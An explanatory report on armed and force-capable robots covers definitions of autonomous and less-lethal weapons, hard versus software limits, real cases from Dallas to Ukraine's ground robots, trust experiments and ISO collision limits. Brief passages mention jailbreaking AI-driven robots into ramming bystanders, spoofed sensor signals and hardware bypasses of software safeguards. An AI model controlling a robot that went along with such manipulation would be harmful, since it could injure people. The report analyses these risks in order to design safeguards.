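# Robots that use force against people, and the case for built-in limits

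## What does it mean for a robot to use force, and where can a limit be placed?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a program, a distant operator or both. Most robots weld, carry or clean, and their makers treat any injury as a failure. Some robots carry weapons; armed drones are the best-known kind, but there are also armed ground robots. In 2016 Chinese researchers showed a guard robot that could patrol by itself and give people electric shocks, according to Security Today's *China Unveils First Robot Security Guard* (2016).

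Robots have since become more general. An embodied AI is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a robot or drone. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between ordinary robots and AI agents, and list parcel delivery, security patrols and care of the elderly among its present uses. They also concede that the name is partly a marketing device. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems whose learned software perceives, reasons, acts and then perceives the result. This excludes a welding arm that repeats a fixed program. A household robot with embodied AI can be dangerous without a built-in weapon, because a robot that can chop vegetables can also hold a knife near a person.

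Engineers can try to prevent robots from using force against people through hardware or software, and lawmakers can forbid it. Which of these approaches could work depends first on who or what decides to use force.

### A person, a program or nobody

News reports often use the term "killer robots" for machines whose weapons are fired by a person. Fortune (2023), for instance, described defence contractors and hobbyists who had attached remote-controlled guns to their robots. In a remote-controlled robot, a human operator decides on the use of force moment by moment, and the machine only carries the gun. Skyborne Technologies has built a four-legged robot that can carry a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. Electronics360 reported that a single controller operates it, though AI software assists with the targeting. That assistance makes it a slightly less clear case of remote control.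 An operator who sees a box drawn around a figure and has one second to press a button still makes a decision, but has less control over it than a soldier looking down a sight.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a machine "decides" only in the sense that its software, not a person, produced the command to attack. Partly autonomous weapons have long existed. CNAS (2021), a publication of an American think tank, describes "fire-and-forget" munitions, which complete an attack by themselves after a person launches them.

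A United Nations expert group has been trying to describe lethal autonomous weapons systems in words that states can accept. Its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair of the talks put "identify" back into the draft, then had to respond to the concern that an extra condition would exclude some weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the description workable and urged states not to weaken it. It is still not law. The talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

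Robots also hurt people when neither an operator nor a program has chosen to use force. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. With armed robots, it is harder to tell an accident from a chosen use of force. The US Defense Department's safety guide for unmanned systems, DoD (2021), lists "inadvertent firing" and firing on unintended targets as separate mishaps. An electrical short that sets off a gun is an accident. If the gun fires on command at the wrong person, it has worked as designed, and the mistake lies in the decision to fire. A false alarm, in which a robot treats a harmless person as a threat, is a mistake of this second kind. Isolating the gun's power supply would prevent the short but not the mistaken decision, even though a newspaper might call both events malfunctions.

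Some cases fit more than one category. People can "jailbreak" an AI model, which means talking it out of its trained restrictions, and Perlo and colleagues report that robots driven by such models have the same weakness. Someone who tricks a robot into ramming a bystander is using it as a weapon, yet the robot's own software plans the movement. Other cases are hard to classify from the outside. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns humanoids for riot control, but it explains its hazard label by citing a store robot's "aggressive" reaction to a push. The word "aggressive" implies a decision, but a robot flinging out an arm to keep its balance could look the same.

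### Lethal force, less-lethal force and threats

Lethal force is force that can be expected to kill, such as gunfire or explosives. Diplomats have found the word "lethal" awkward, and Reaching Critical Will noted that the chair of the UN talks removed a definition of it from the draft.

Less-lethal force, such as irritant spray, electric shock or rubber bullets, is meant to stop or deter a person rather than kill them. The United Nations' human rights guidance for police (2019) defines less-lethal weapons as those with a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms in expected or reasonably foreseeable use. The guidance, published in final form as *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020), avoids the term "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. A rubber bullet to the head can fracture the skull, so the 2019 text says such projectiles should land within a 10-centimetre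 circle around the point of aim. A robot firing on the move would have to meet the same standard.

A robot can use force without firing a weapon. The guidance defines the use of force as physical means to coerce or influence behaviour or to damage property, and it includes pointing a weapon at someone with a threat to fire. A robot that aims a launcher and orders a person to stop is therefore using force. A robot that blocks a doorway arguably is too, since its body is the physical means. A spoken warning from an unarmed robot probably doesn't meet the definition. A limit that only prohibits firing would still allow a robot to aim at people, who may panic or fight back.

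### A guard robot and a man at night

An invented case makes the safeguards easier to compare. A guard robot patrols a warehouse yard at two in the morning. It has wheels, cameras, a microphone, a loudspeaker and a launcher that fires a chemical irritant, which burns the eyes and makes breathing painful. Its software detects a man near the fence with something dark in his hand. The robot tells him to stop and put the object down, but he keeps walking.

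The object may be a crowbar or a phone. The man may be a burglar or a deaf employee on his way to his car. He may also be about to attack a night watchman standing just outside the robot's view. The robot may not be able to determine any of this from its cameras in time.

All the parts of this robot exist. The Chinese guard robot of 2016 combined automatic patrols with a shock weapon and an option for remote control. Commercial practice is often more cautious. SecurityInfoWatch's product notice *Knightscope Autonomous Security Force* describes a robot that patrols as a visible deterrent alongside licensed human agents, some of them armed.

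The UN guidance, which addresses private security companies as well as police, gives a standard for the man at the fence. Force must be necessary, meaning that no reasonable alternative appears available at that moment, and proportionate to the threat. An imminent threat is one that people can reasonably expect to materialise within a split second or, at most, several seconds. The guidance rules out force likely to cause moderate or severe injury merely to make a passive person comply, so the man's failure to obey the robot's warning would do little to justify firing. Firing would be lawful by this standard only if a person or machine established within seconds that he was about to hurt someone.

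### From the sensor to the injury

According to CNAS, armed forces refer to the series of steps ending in an attack as a "kill chain" or "detect-to-engage" sequence. The guard robot's sequence has four steps: perception, planning, motor command and weapon.

In perception, software turns raw signals such as camera pixels into a description such as "adult, nine metres away, approaching, object in right hand, probably a knife". False alarms start at this step, and attacks can too. Feng and colleagues describe how false signals fed to a robot's sensors can lead to unsafe movement if nothing detects them. Better sensors reduce the errors, but none of the usual safeguards blocks harm at this step, and any later check that relies on the same description will be affected by its mistakes.

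In planning, the robot chooses how to respond to the description. The guard robot might repeat the warning, back away, call a human or fire. Older robots follow written rules at this stage, while newer ones may use an AI model that takes in images and text and produces the next action. A trained refusal, meaning the model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests, also applies here. It can miss an instruction like "Clear the gate" because, as Feng and colleagues point out, checks on text do not verify whether an action is physically safe, and an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement.

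One possible limit is to require human approval before the robot carries out its plan. The Defense Department's guide recommends that weapons fire only with consent from a human, or from a "control entity" using criteria that an operator set or verified beforehand. Under its glossary's definition, a control entity may be software. Under that reading, the launcher could fire while the person who approved the criteria hours earlier is asleep. The guide limits the delay between approval and firing by recommending that an operator's approval of a target expire after a suitable time. It also distinguishes systems that wait for approval from systems that proceed unless a supervisor intervenes. The difference is large for the guard robot, because if its supervisor is distracted, only the second kind of system would fire.

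Next, the robot turns the plan into motor commands, such as wheel speeds, the angle of the launcher and an electrical signal to fire. A safety filter is software between the planner and the motors that checks each command and blocks or changes unsafe ones. It might stop the robot from driving at a person, or block every firing signal. Designers can also cap force and speed at this step, with a limit in the motor controller or with motors too weak to exceed the cap.

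Designers can fit a weapon with an interlock, a device that keeps a weapon or motor from working unless separate conditions are met. The Defense Department's guide describes a strict version. Arming and firing each need their own message, the messages must arrive in the right order, each must follow from a separate act by the controller, and they should not both originate in the robot. The weapon's firing circuit stays disconnected from the robot's power until firing is intended. Designers can also leave the weapon off, which removes the last step for the launcher, but the robot still has its weight, its speed and any mechanical arms.

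An emergency stop works across the whole chain. It brings the machine to a safe state whatever its software is doing, provided that it acts before the shot. Fail-safe design similarly leaves the machine in its least dangerous state after a fault or a lost signal. The guard robot would have its wheels braked and its launcher disabled. The meaning of "safe" can vary, however. The Defense Department's glossary defines a safe state as one in which a system can do no harm, but elsewhere the same guide counts "weapons armed" as a safe state while a system is engaging a target, "except to the enemy".

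### Which safeguards are hard limits

A hard limit, or hardwired limit, on what a robot can do is one that its decision-making software cannot change or override. The test is whether the limit would still prevent the harm if that software produced the worst command it could, through error, manipulation or bad training. For most safeguards, that depends on how engineers build them.

| Safeguard | Hard limit if | Not a hard limit if |
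|---|---|---|
| No weapon fitted | the robot cannot pick up or operate one | it has hands that can hold one |
| Interlock | at least one condition comes from outside the robot's software, such as a key turned by a guard | the software can supply every condition |
| Cap on force and speed | the motors are too weak, or a separate controller enforces the cap | the planner can rewrite the setting |
| Safety filter | every command passes through it and the planner cannot alter it | the planner can edit it, switch it off or go around it |
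| Trained refusal | never, since it is part of the decision-making software | always |
| Human approval | the firing circuit needs the person's signal | the software has only an instruction to ask |
| Emergency stop | it cuts power or engages brakes directly | it sends a request that the same software must carry out |

The Defense Department's guide ranks safety measures by effectiveness, following a US military standard. The most effective is removing the hazard through design, followed by reducing it, adding engineered devices, providing warnings, and finally using procedures, training and protective equipment. By that ranking, building a robot without a launcher is safer than fitting the launcher with an interlock, which is safer than ordering operators to be careful.

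Hard limits restrain the robot's software but may not restrain the people who use it. An interlock that opens with a guard's key won't stop a guard who wants to hurt someone. People can also tamper with hard limits, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that hardware weaknesses can bypass software safeguards entirely.

A hard limit is easiest to build around something that a simple device can measure or switch, such as speed, distance or the current in a firing circuit. "Never fire" can be enforced this way, but "fire only at someone who is about to hurt another person" requires a judgement about intent, which no switch can detect. That limit depends on the robot's own perception and planning, or on a human who sees what its cameras show.

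The main question is whether a guard robot should be unable to fire, or able to fire when it judges that it must. If it cannot fire, a false alarm will not put irritant in the eyes of a deaf employee holding a phone, but the robot will also not stop a man who does have a crowbar and is within reach of the watchman. If it can fire on its own judgement, it might protect the watchman or injure the employee. An operator with the only firing key could perhaps tell the two cases apart, if the radio link holds and there is time to look.

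## Where have robots used or threatened force, and how did people respond?

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot. The suspect was a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine others, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). When negotiations broke down, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and set off the charge. The police chief said they used about a pound of plastic explosive.

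People made all the decisions in Dallas. They judged that this was the right man, that he was still dangerous and that they had run out of other options, and they chose when to detonate the explosive. Using the robot meant that no officer had to walk into his line of fire. The robot had come to the police without a weapon, but they were still able to attach one.

Few police forces have followed Dallas. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari's *Regulating Police Robots* calls robotic force by police rare and describes bomb-disposal robots as largely remote-controlled. In the same year as the Dallas killing, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department ended a standoff by using a robot to take a gun from a barricaded hostage-taker. Police outside the United States have used robots that deliver electric shocks, pepper spray, tear gas or paintballs. San Francisco voted in 2022 to let its police use robots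 with explosives, then withdrew permission after a public backlash. Michael White, a criminologist whom Har and Lauer interviewed, doubted that many police departments would buy deadlier products. White said companies had already tried to sell departments body cameras with facial recognition, and the departments did not want them.

### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a weapon on a fixed mount, with cameras that find and follow a target. The best known is South Korea's SGR-A1, a machine gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea. It could detect an approaching person, demand a password through a loudspeaker and raise an alarm if the answer was wrong. The South Korean army installed it for a trial at a guard post in the demilitarised zone in 2010.

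Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that a Samsung engineer wanted a human to make the final decision to shoot, but that the gun had an automatic mode. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both statements may be true if the company removed the mode or the army never switched it on. There are no known reports of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

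DoDAAM, another South Korean company, was more open about its own sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. The company told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself and that customers had asked for safeguards. In the revised version, an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give permission to shoot. The need for an operator is a hard limit only if the firing circuit physically cannot work without one.

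Israel's army has used mounted guns against crowds, with soldiers at the controls. In 2022 the Associated Press reported on remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, in Hebron and above the al-Aroub refugee camp, that could fire less-lethal weapons: tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. AI software helped to track targets. Witnesses in the camp said the turrets fired at young Palestinians who were throwing stones and firebombs. People facing a turret can't tell whether a soldier or a program is aiming it.

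### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most cited example of a machine attacking people autonomously comes from a March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself in the attack.

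The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. This describes what the drone could do, but doesn't establish that any Kargu-2 flew without an operator and picked out a person. The panel did not say that one had killed anybody. The panel's sentence about the retreat also lists ordinary remote-controlled drones alongside the Kargu-2, so a reader can't tell which did what. The maker, STM, denied the account. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

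A log from the drone or testimony from its crew could settle whether it chose its own target, but neither is public. The wreck alone probably could not, since a Kargu-2 that a person steered into a truck would leave much the same debris as one that selected the truck itself. The panel was clearer about how the soldiers reacted. It reported that they had no training against such weapons and usually retreated in disarray while the drones kept harassing them.

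### Ukraine's ground robots

Far more cases come from the war in Ukraine than from anywhere else, and most involve flying drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credited drones with about 95% of Russian losses along the front, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Ground robots are slower and get stuck, and both armies first used them mainly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines.

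Russia tried an early attack with ground robots in 2024. Its army sent at least two small tracked robots with grenade launchers forward near the ruins of Bakhmut, but the assault failed, according to Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, which drew on a Forbes article.

*Russian men v Ukrainian robots* describes an attack in which Ukraine's Khartiia brigade sent robots ahead of its infantry. Robots with machine guns pinned down the Russian defenders while another robot approached their dugout, dropped two anti-tank mines inside the trench line and withdrew before they exploded. The infantry followed and suffered casualties on the way. Soldiers then had to fetch two of the robots by hand, because one was stuck in a rut and the other had run out of power.

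The first well-documented surrender to ground robots took place in July 2025, when Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position with aerial drones and ground robots that carried explosives. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) quoted the brigade's post from that month, which said that the soldiers inside the ruined dugout gave up as the next robot approached. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the attack, said in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution* that the first robot blew up the entrance. As the second came near, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to show that they were ready to surrender. Aerial drones escorted two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position, where soldiers took them prisoner.

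The brigade wrote in its post that the operation had needed no infantry. Zinkevych said an infantry group entered the position afterwards and took control without firing a shot. The two accounts agree if "the operation" means only the fighting, but the robots did not hold the ground or take charge of the prisoners. The brigade also referred to the soldiers "who survived", which implies that the attack had killed others before the sign went up.

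The July 2025 attack became famous in April 2026, after President Volodymyr Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that the occupiers had surrendered. He gave neither date nor place. Defense One identified the attack as the July 2025 one, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested a Khartiia operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025. That operation involved about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. A drone nearly destroyed one of the robots, which then fired a machine gun at the Russian line. The Wall Street Journal, which had watched footage of the fight, reported no surrender, and a brigade spokesperson said that Ukrainian soldiers had found Russian corpses in the position. Defense One's identification fits Zelensky's words better, because the July post mentions a surrender.

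Zelensky also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each had saved lives because a robot went in a soldier's place. Not all of these missions were attacks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the robots are used extensively for evacuation, resupply, engineering and mine clearing, and predicts that support work will remain their main contribution for the foreseeable future.

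Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022, often enough for Ukraine to organise the practice in a programme called "I Want to Live". 404 Media described how a soldier texts ahead to make an appointment, waits for the drone and follows it with hands raised. The Russians in the dugout in 2025 may therefore have known that they could surrender to a machine. Their sign depended on a person watching the robot's camera who could read it and call off the attack. An autonomous weapon would need software that could recognise surrender from a cardboard sign, a white cloth or a wounded man unable to raise his arms.

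### Larger assaults, and who controls them

Ukrainian units tried more ambitious attacks in 2026. In February a Khartiia regiment cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk with ground robots and drones, without sending in infantry, according to the Milwaukee Independent. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of land under Russian occupation. Early in November the Ukrainian army sent 28 ground robots with grenade launchers against Russian positions near Lyman. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* called it the first mechanised assault by ground robots alone, and said Ukraine had no casualties because the robots were remotely controlled. Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the robots.

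Soldiers facing a robot in combat mostly try to destroy it. A Ukrainian soldier told the Milwaukee Independent that enemy drones try to hit a ground robot as soon as it reaches the front line. Zinkevych defended accepting these losses, saying "It is better to throw in metal than people" in The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that human operators controlled the robots in the 2025 attack, which The Star called "automated". *How drones and ground robots are reshaping war in Ukraine* (Zander, 2026) describes the weapon-carrying robots near Kupiansk as remote-controlled, and RAND found that most ground robots in the war were too. Some have autonomous functions, such as highlighting an enemy position on the operator's screen, but most still cannot drive themselves. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in February 2026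 that Ukraine had experimented with autonomous navigation but had not made it reliable for ground robots.

The unreliability of remote control pushes both armies towards autonomy. The enemy can jam a radio link, and terrain or bad weather can break it. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. A robot that could finish its task after losing contact would avoid these problems, but there would no longer be a person who might notice a cardboard sign.

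Some flying drones are already partly autonomous. Russia's Lancet guides itself on its final approach by matching its camera picture to stored maps. Defense One noted that this works well enough for Russia partly because its forces care less about collateral damage or about hitting the right target. A person sends the Lancet towards a target, so it is not a fully autonomous weapon as long as the target stays put. If a different vehicle has taken the same spot by the time the drone arrives, it attacks a vehicle that the person did not choose.

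### Humanoids: what they have done and what their makers promise

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, builds a humanoid robot called Phantom and openly wants to arm it. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, argues that a human-shaped robot can use existing tools and weapons because they are made for human hands. In a 2025 interview, he said that the first robot through a door has to be "deadly", since enemies would not reveal themselves to a docile one (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*).

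In February 2026 the company delivered two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, cited a Time report that they would first support reconnaissance at the front and that the model could operate small arms from pistols to M-16 rifles. But in June, Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?*, drawing on BBC reporting, said the MK-1 had no battery, was not weatherproof, could not get up after a fall and lacked the hand strength to fire a weapon. A later report says the MK-1 had a battery that ran down too soon, so whether the robot had one is unclear. The weak hands matter most to anyone worried about an armed Phantom because they are a hardware limit, though an accidental one that the company intends to remove.

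Accounts of the Ukrainian trial also differ. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* reported that the pilot with the US military covers handling weapons but not firing them, while testing in Ukraine includes weaponisation. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* described logistics runs and reconnaissance, and stated that no humanoid robot had fired a weapon in a conflict. In November, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) also described the trial as non-combat. "Weaponisation" might mean anything from picking up an unloaded rifle to shooting at a target, but no source reports that a Phantom shot at a person.

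Foundation says it has 24 million dollars in Pentagon contracts, but the money is for research. The Next Web stressed that this is not a production order, which usually comes only after billions of dollars and years of testing. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* reported in November that experts dispute the company's claims about both its contracts and its battlefield deployments, and that federal records conflict with them. Much of the other coverage relies on interviews with Foundation's executives, so it adds little independent support for the 24 million dollar figure.

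Foundation's timetable is short. In the spring, Pathak told Semafor that the company planned to "validate this year and scale next year" (*Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*). The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported that it aimed to reach US front lines within 18 months, and Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reported that it planned to begin testing weapons options in 2027. Foundation also aims to build 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, but had built about ten by September 2026.

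Foundation's second model, the Phantom MK2, corrects some of the first one's faults. According to InternetUA, it resists rain and dust and can carry up to 91 kilograms, and its control system may learn a task from as few as 60 human demonstrations. Early production should begin in 2027, but the company ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late. Foundation says a human must make the final decision on using force. It describes its current defence work as logistics, but does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

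Fedorov has gone further and called for "full autonomy". Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister in July 2026, and in late September Fedorov launched a private initiative called Army of Robots. He said humanoids would start with simple jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor, but the longer-term aim is combat. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* relayed a report that he wants a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) described the six-month goal more mildly, as getting a humanoid into combat, and added the goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year.

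By Zelensky's account, Ukraine had already taken a position without infantry in July 2025. Fedorov may have a stricter standard in mind, perhaps one in which robots also hold the ground afterwards. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*, lists holding positions among the jobs he wants machines to do. He wants tens of thousands of robots at 10,000 to 20,000 dollars each. His Army of Drones, launched in 2022, makes the plan more credible than a start-up's marketing. But it is still only a plan, and it depends on humanoids, which Dean Fankhauser of the advisory firm Robozaps told the BBC have trouble with even basic warehouse tasks. Unarmed humanoids have also injured people by accident.

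### Experiments on people facing security robots

Armies publish little about how people behave in front of an armed robot, so researchers have mostly studied volunteers who were in no danger. In *Politeness Counts* (2019), Inbar and Meyer ran four experiments on guards who control access to a place. Participants saw still pictures or animations in which a robot or human guard treated people of different ages and sexes with varying politeness. The guard's politeness strongly affected what participants thought of the guard, but the age and sex of the person at the checkpoint made no significant difference. Participants also judged robot and human guards similarly, which suggests that people may expect the same manners from both.

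Lyons and colleagues came closer to the use of force in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, published in 2021. They showed 320 people a video of a real robot checking the credentials of three visitors. The robot used a non-lethal device on one of them, who was working with the researchers. The team varied how reliable the robot's decisions were and what it had said about its intentions, with four versions of each. Each participant saw one of the sixteen combinations, with about 20 people assigned to each.

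The robot's reliability affected both how much participants trusted it and how trustworthy they judged it to be, while its stated intentions affected only how trustworthy they judged it. Participants were also more favourable to using such a robot in military settings than in public ones. The effect of stated intentions is a little worrying, because a manufacturer can easily rewrite how a robot introduces itself without changing when it fires.

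In *Trusting Robocop*, an earlier 2019 study by Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 200 people watched a similar video. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. A viewer who gives the robot the benefit of the doubt here is in effect siding against a person who may have done nothing wrong.

Opinion surveys on lethal autonomous weapons show more resistance. In a 28-country Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed using them in war and 21% supported it. Someone could oppose those weapons and still approve of what the Dallas police did, because a person made the decision there. The survey is therefore a poor guide to opinion on armed police robots, and San Francisco's reversal is better evidence of how strongly a local public can object.

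### What videos leave out

Someone watching a video knows that the robot cannot reach them. They have time to think, can hear the warning clearly, and are judging how a stranger is treated. The man at the warehouse fence has none of these advantages, and he might be drunk, frightened or unable to hear. Questionnaires also record what people say about a robot, not whether they would stop, run, argue or hit it, and nobody can ethically threaten volunteers with a weapon to find out.

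Experiments with physical robots suggest that people's behavior can differ greatly from what questionnaires and simulations predict. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers through a building and then set off a fire alarm amid artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. In the team's earlier on-screen simulations, people had been less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake. People might similarly obey a robot with a launcher more than questionnaires predict, even if it has wrongly stopped them before.

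In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, a 2018 field experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a two-armed research robot gave people instructions, with cues meant to convey authority and aggression. Participants who found the robot more aggressive were not significantly more or less likely to comply. This doesn't support the idea that a guard robot needs to be menacing to be obeyed, although the robot had no weapon and the participants had little to lose by walking away.

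Everyday encounters can also go wrong when people expect more help than a robot can give. NBC News reported in 2019 that a woman in Huntington Park, California, ran to a police patrol robot to report a fight and pressed its emergency button. The button was not yet connected to the police department, and the robot told her to step out of the way.

### How often did software decide?

Public evidence does not establish that software alone selected and attacked a person in any of these cases. Officers decided to use force in Dallas, and soldiers did in the West Bank. As far as published accounts show, operators controlled the ground robots in Ukraine. Two flying drones, the Kargu-2 and the Ukrainian Saker Scout, remain possible exceptions. The Saker Scout's developer told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked targets without human control on a small scale. That evidence comes from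 a company with a product to sell, and the targets it described were military vehicles, which may or may not have had people in them.

The true number of self-guided attacks could be higher, because armies rarely release logs and these attacks look like any others from the ground. Few of them are likely to involve ground robots while those robots still need a person to steer them around ruts.

The record therefore contains almost no evidence on how well a robot would judge when force is justified. There is more evidence on remote control, where the operator's intentions matter most. A hard limit requiring a human signal before every shot would have allowed the killing in Dallas and the attack on the dugout, but it would also have kept someone at the screen to see the cardboard sign.

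## Can limits on a robot's strength and hardware prevent violence?

Factories have the longest experience of keeping robots from hurting people, and for decades they relied mainly on fences. Then manufacturers began to sell collaborative robots, light arms that work next to people without a fence, and engineers had to decide how hard a machine may bump into a worker. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards, addressed this question in ISO/TS 15066. The document describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. One of them, "power and force limiting", caps the force and pressure that a collision may put on each part of the body.

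ISO copied these caps unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations, when it revised the standard in 2025 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The revision also applies the label "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots themselves, because users had come to believe that collaborative robots were safe by design.

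### How hard a robot may hit someone

The caps come largely from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts before injury, so the caps leave some margin, at least for healthy adults. The presses were slow, and people tolerate a brief knock better than a sustained push, so ISO allows at least twice the force for contact shorter than half a second.

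*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values for each body region. The limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The chest has a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective mass, the part of the body's mass that resists the blow, of 40 kg. The limit for the face is only 65 N. The face is three times as stiff as the chest and has an effective mass of 4.4 kg.

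A robot needs a speed limit rather than a force limit, because by the time it measures too much force it has already hit someone. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed from a simple model. A robot part of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, which is at rest, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where

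μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

is the combined, or "reduced", mass of the two. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO estimates a robot arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts carrying 2 kg has an effective mass of 10 kg. If the arm might hit someone's chest, which is treated as 40 kg, the combined mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg. The force limit for a brief knock is 2 × 140 = 280 N, and the chest's stiffness is 25,000 N per metre. The arm may move at up to 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second, which is around half of walking pace. At that speed, the chest would absorb about 1.6 joules, as much as from a half-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 32 centimetres.

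The speed limit is lower for someone with their back to a wall, who cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the trapped body part as infinitely heavy and using the sustained limit, which lowers the same arm's speed limit to 0.28 metres per second. For a trapped hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second for two commercial arms. Most factories have no sensors that can reliably detect which body part is in the way, so they have to set the speed for the worst case.

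A designer can also make the robot too weak and light to hit hard. In eight trials at close to its top speed, ARMADA, the two-armed robot in *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025), struck a force gauge with an average of 50.5 N and a maximum of 52.2 N. The paper estimates that a human palm strike at a similar speed delivers about 575 N. A software error could hardly make ARMADA hit much harder while its hands are empty.

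### Why humanoids strain this approach

A humanoid cannot be so weak. Lifting a 20-kilogram box takes almost 200 N, more than the sustained limit for the chest, and a robot that can push up with that force can usually push forwards with it. The legs are a bigger problem. A walking robot's foot stands still for about half of each stride, so it must swing forward at about twice the walking speed. If the foot had to stay under the limit of 0.63 metres per second, the robot would walk at about 0.3 metres per second, and it could not take the quick step needed to recover from a stumble.

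A humanoid robot that stumbles can fall on someone. The Unitree G1, a small and fairly cheap Chinese humanoid, weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg), according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 157 joules, a hundred times what the chest absorbs in the worked example. A person standing nearby would absorb only part of that energy, but even a small part would exceed the limit. Cutting the power does not help, because a robot that needs power to balance then falls over.

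MIT Technology Review reported that a study group at the engineering association IEEE considered stability the main safety problem of humanoids. The group's leader, Prather (2025), wrote in *IEEE Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development* that the current standards framework does not suit these robots. According to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was once far too close to a humanoid when it fell and has not dared to approach a walking one since.

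So far, industry has gone back to fencing robots off from people. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* that all humanoids currently have to work in cells that keep people away. Some robots instead stop whenever a person comes near. An expert quoted by Tech Briefs objected that a humanoid's main value lies in touching things, which is hard to do if all contact is forbidden.

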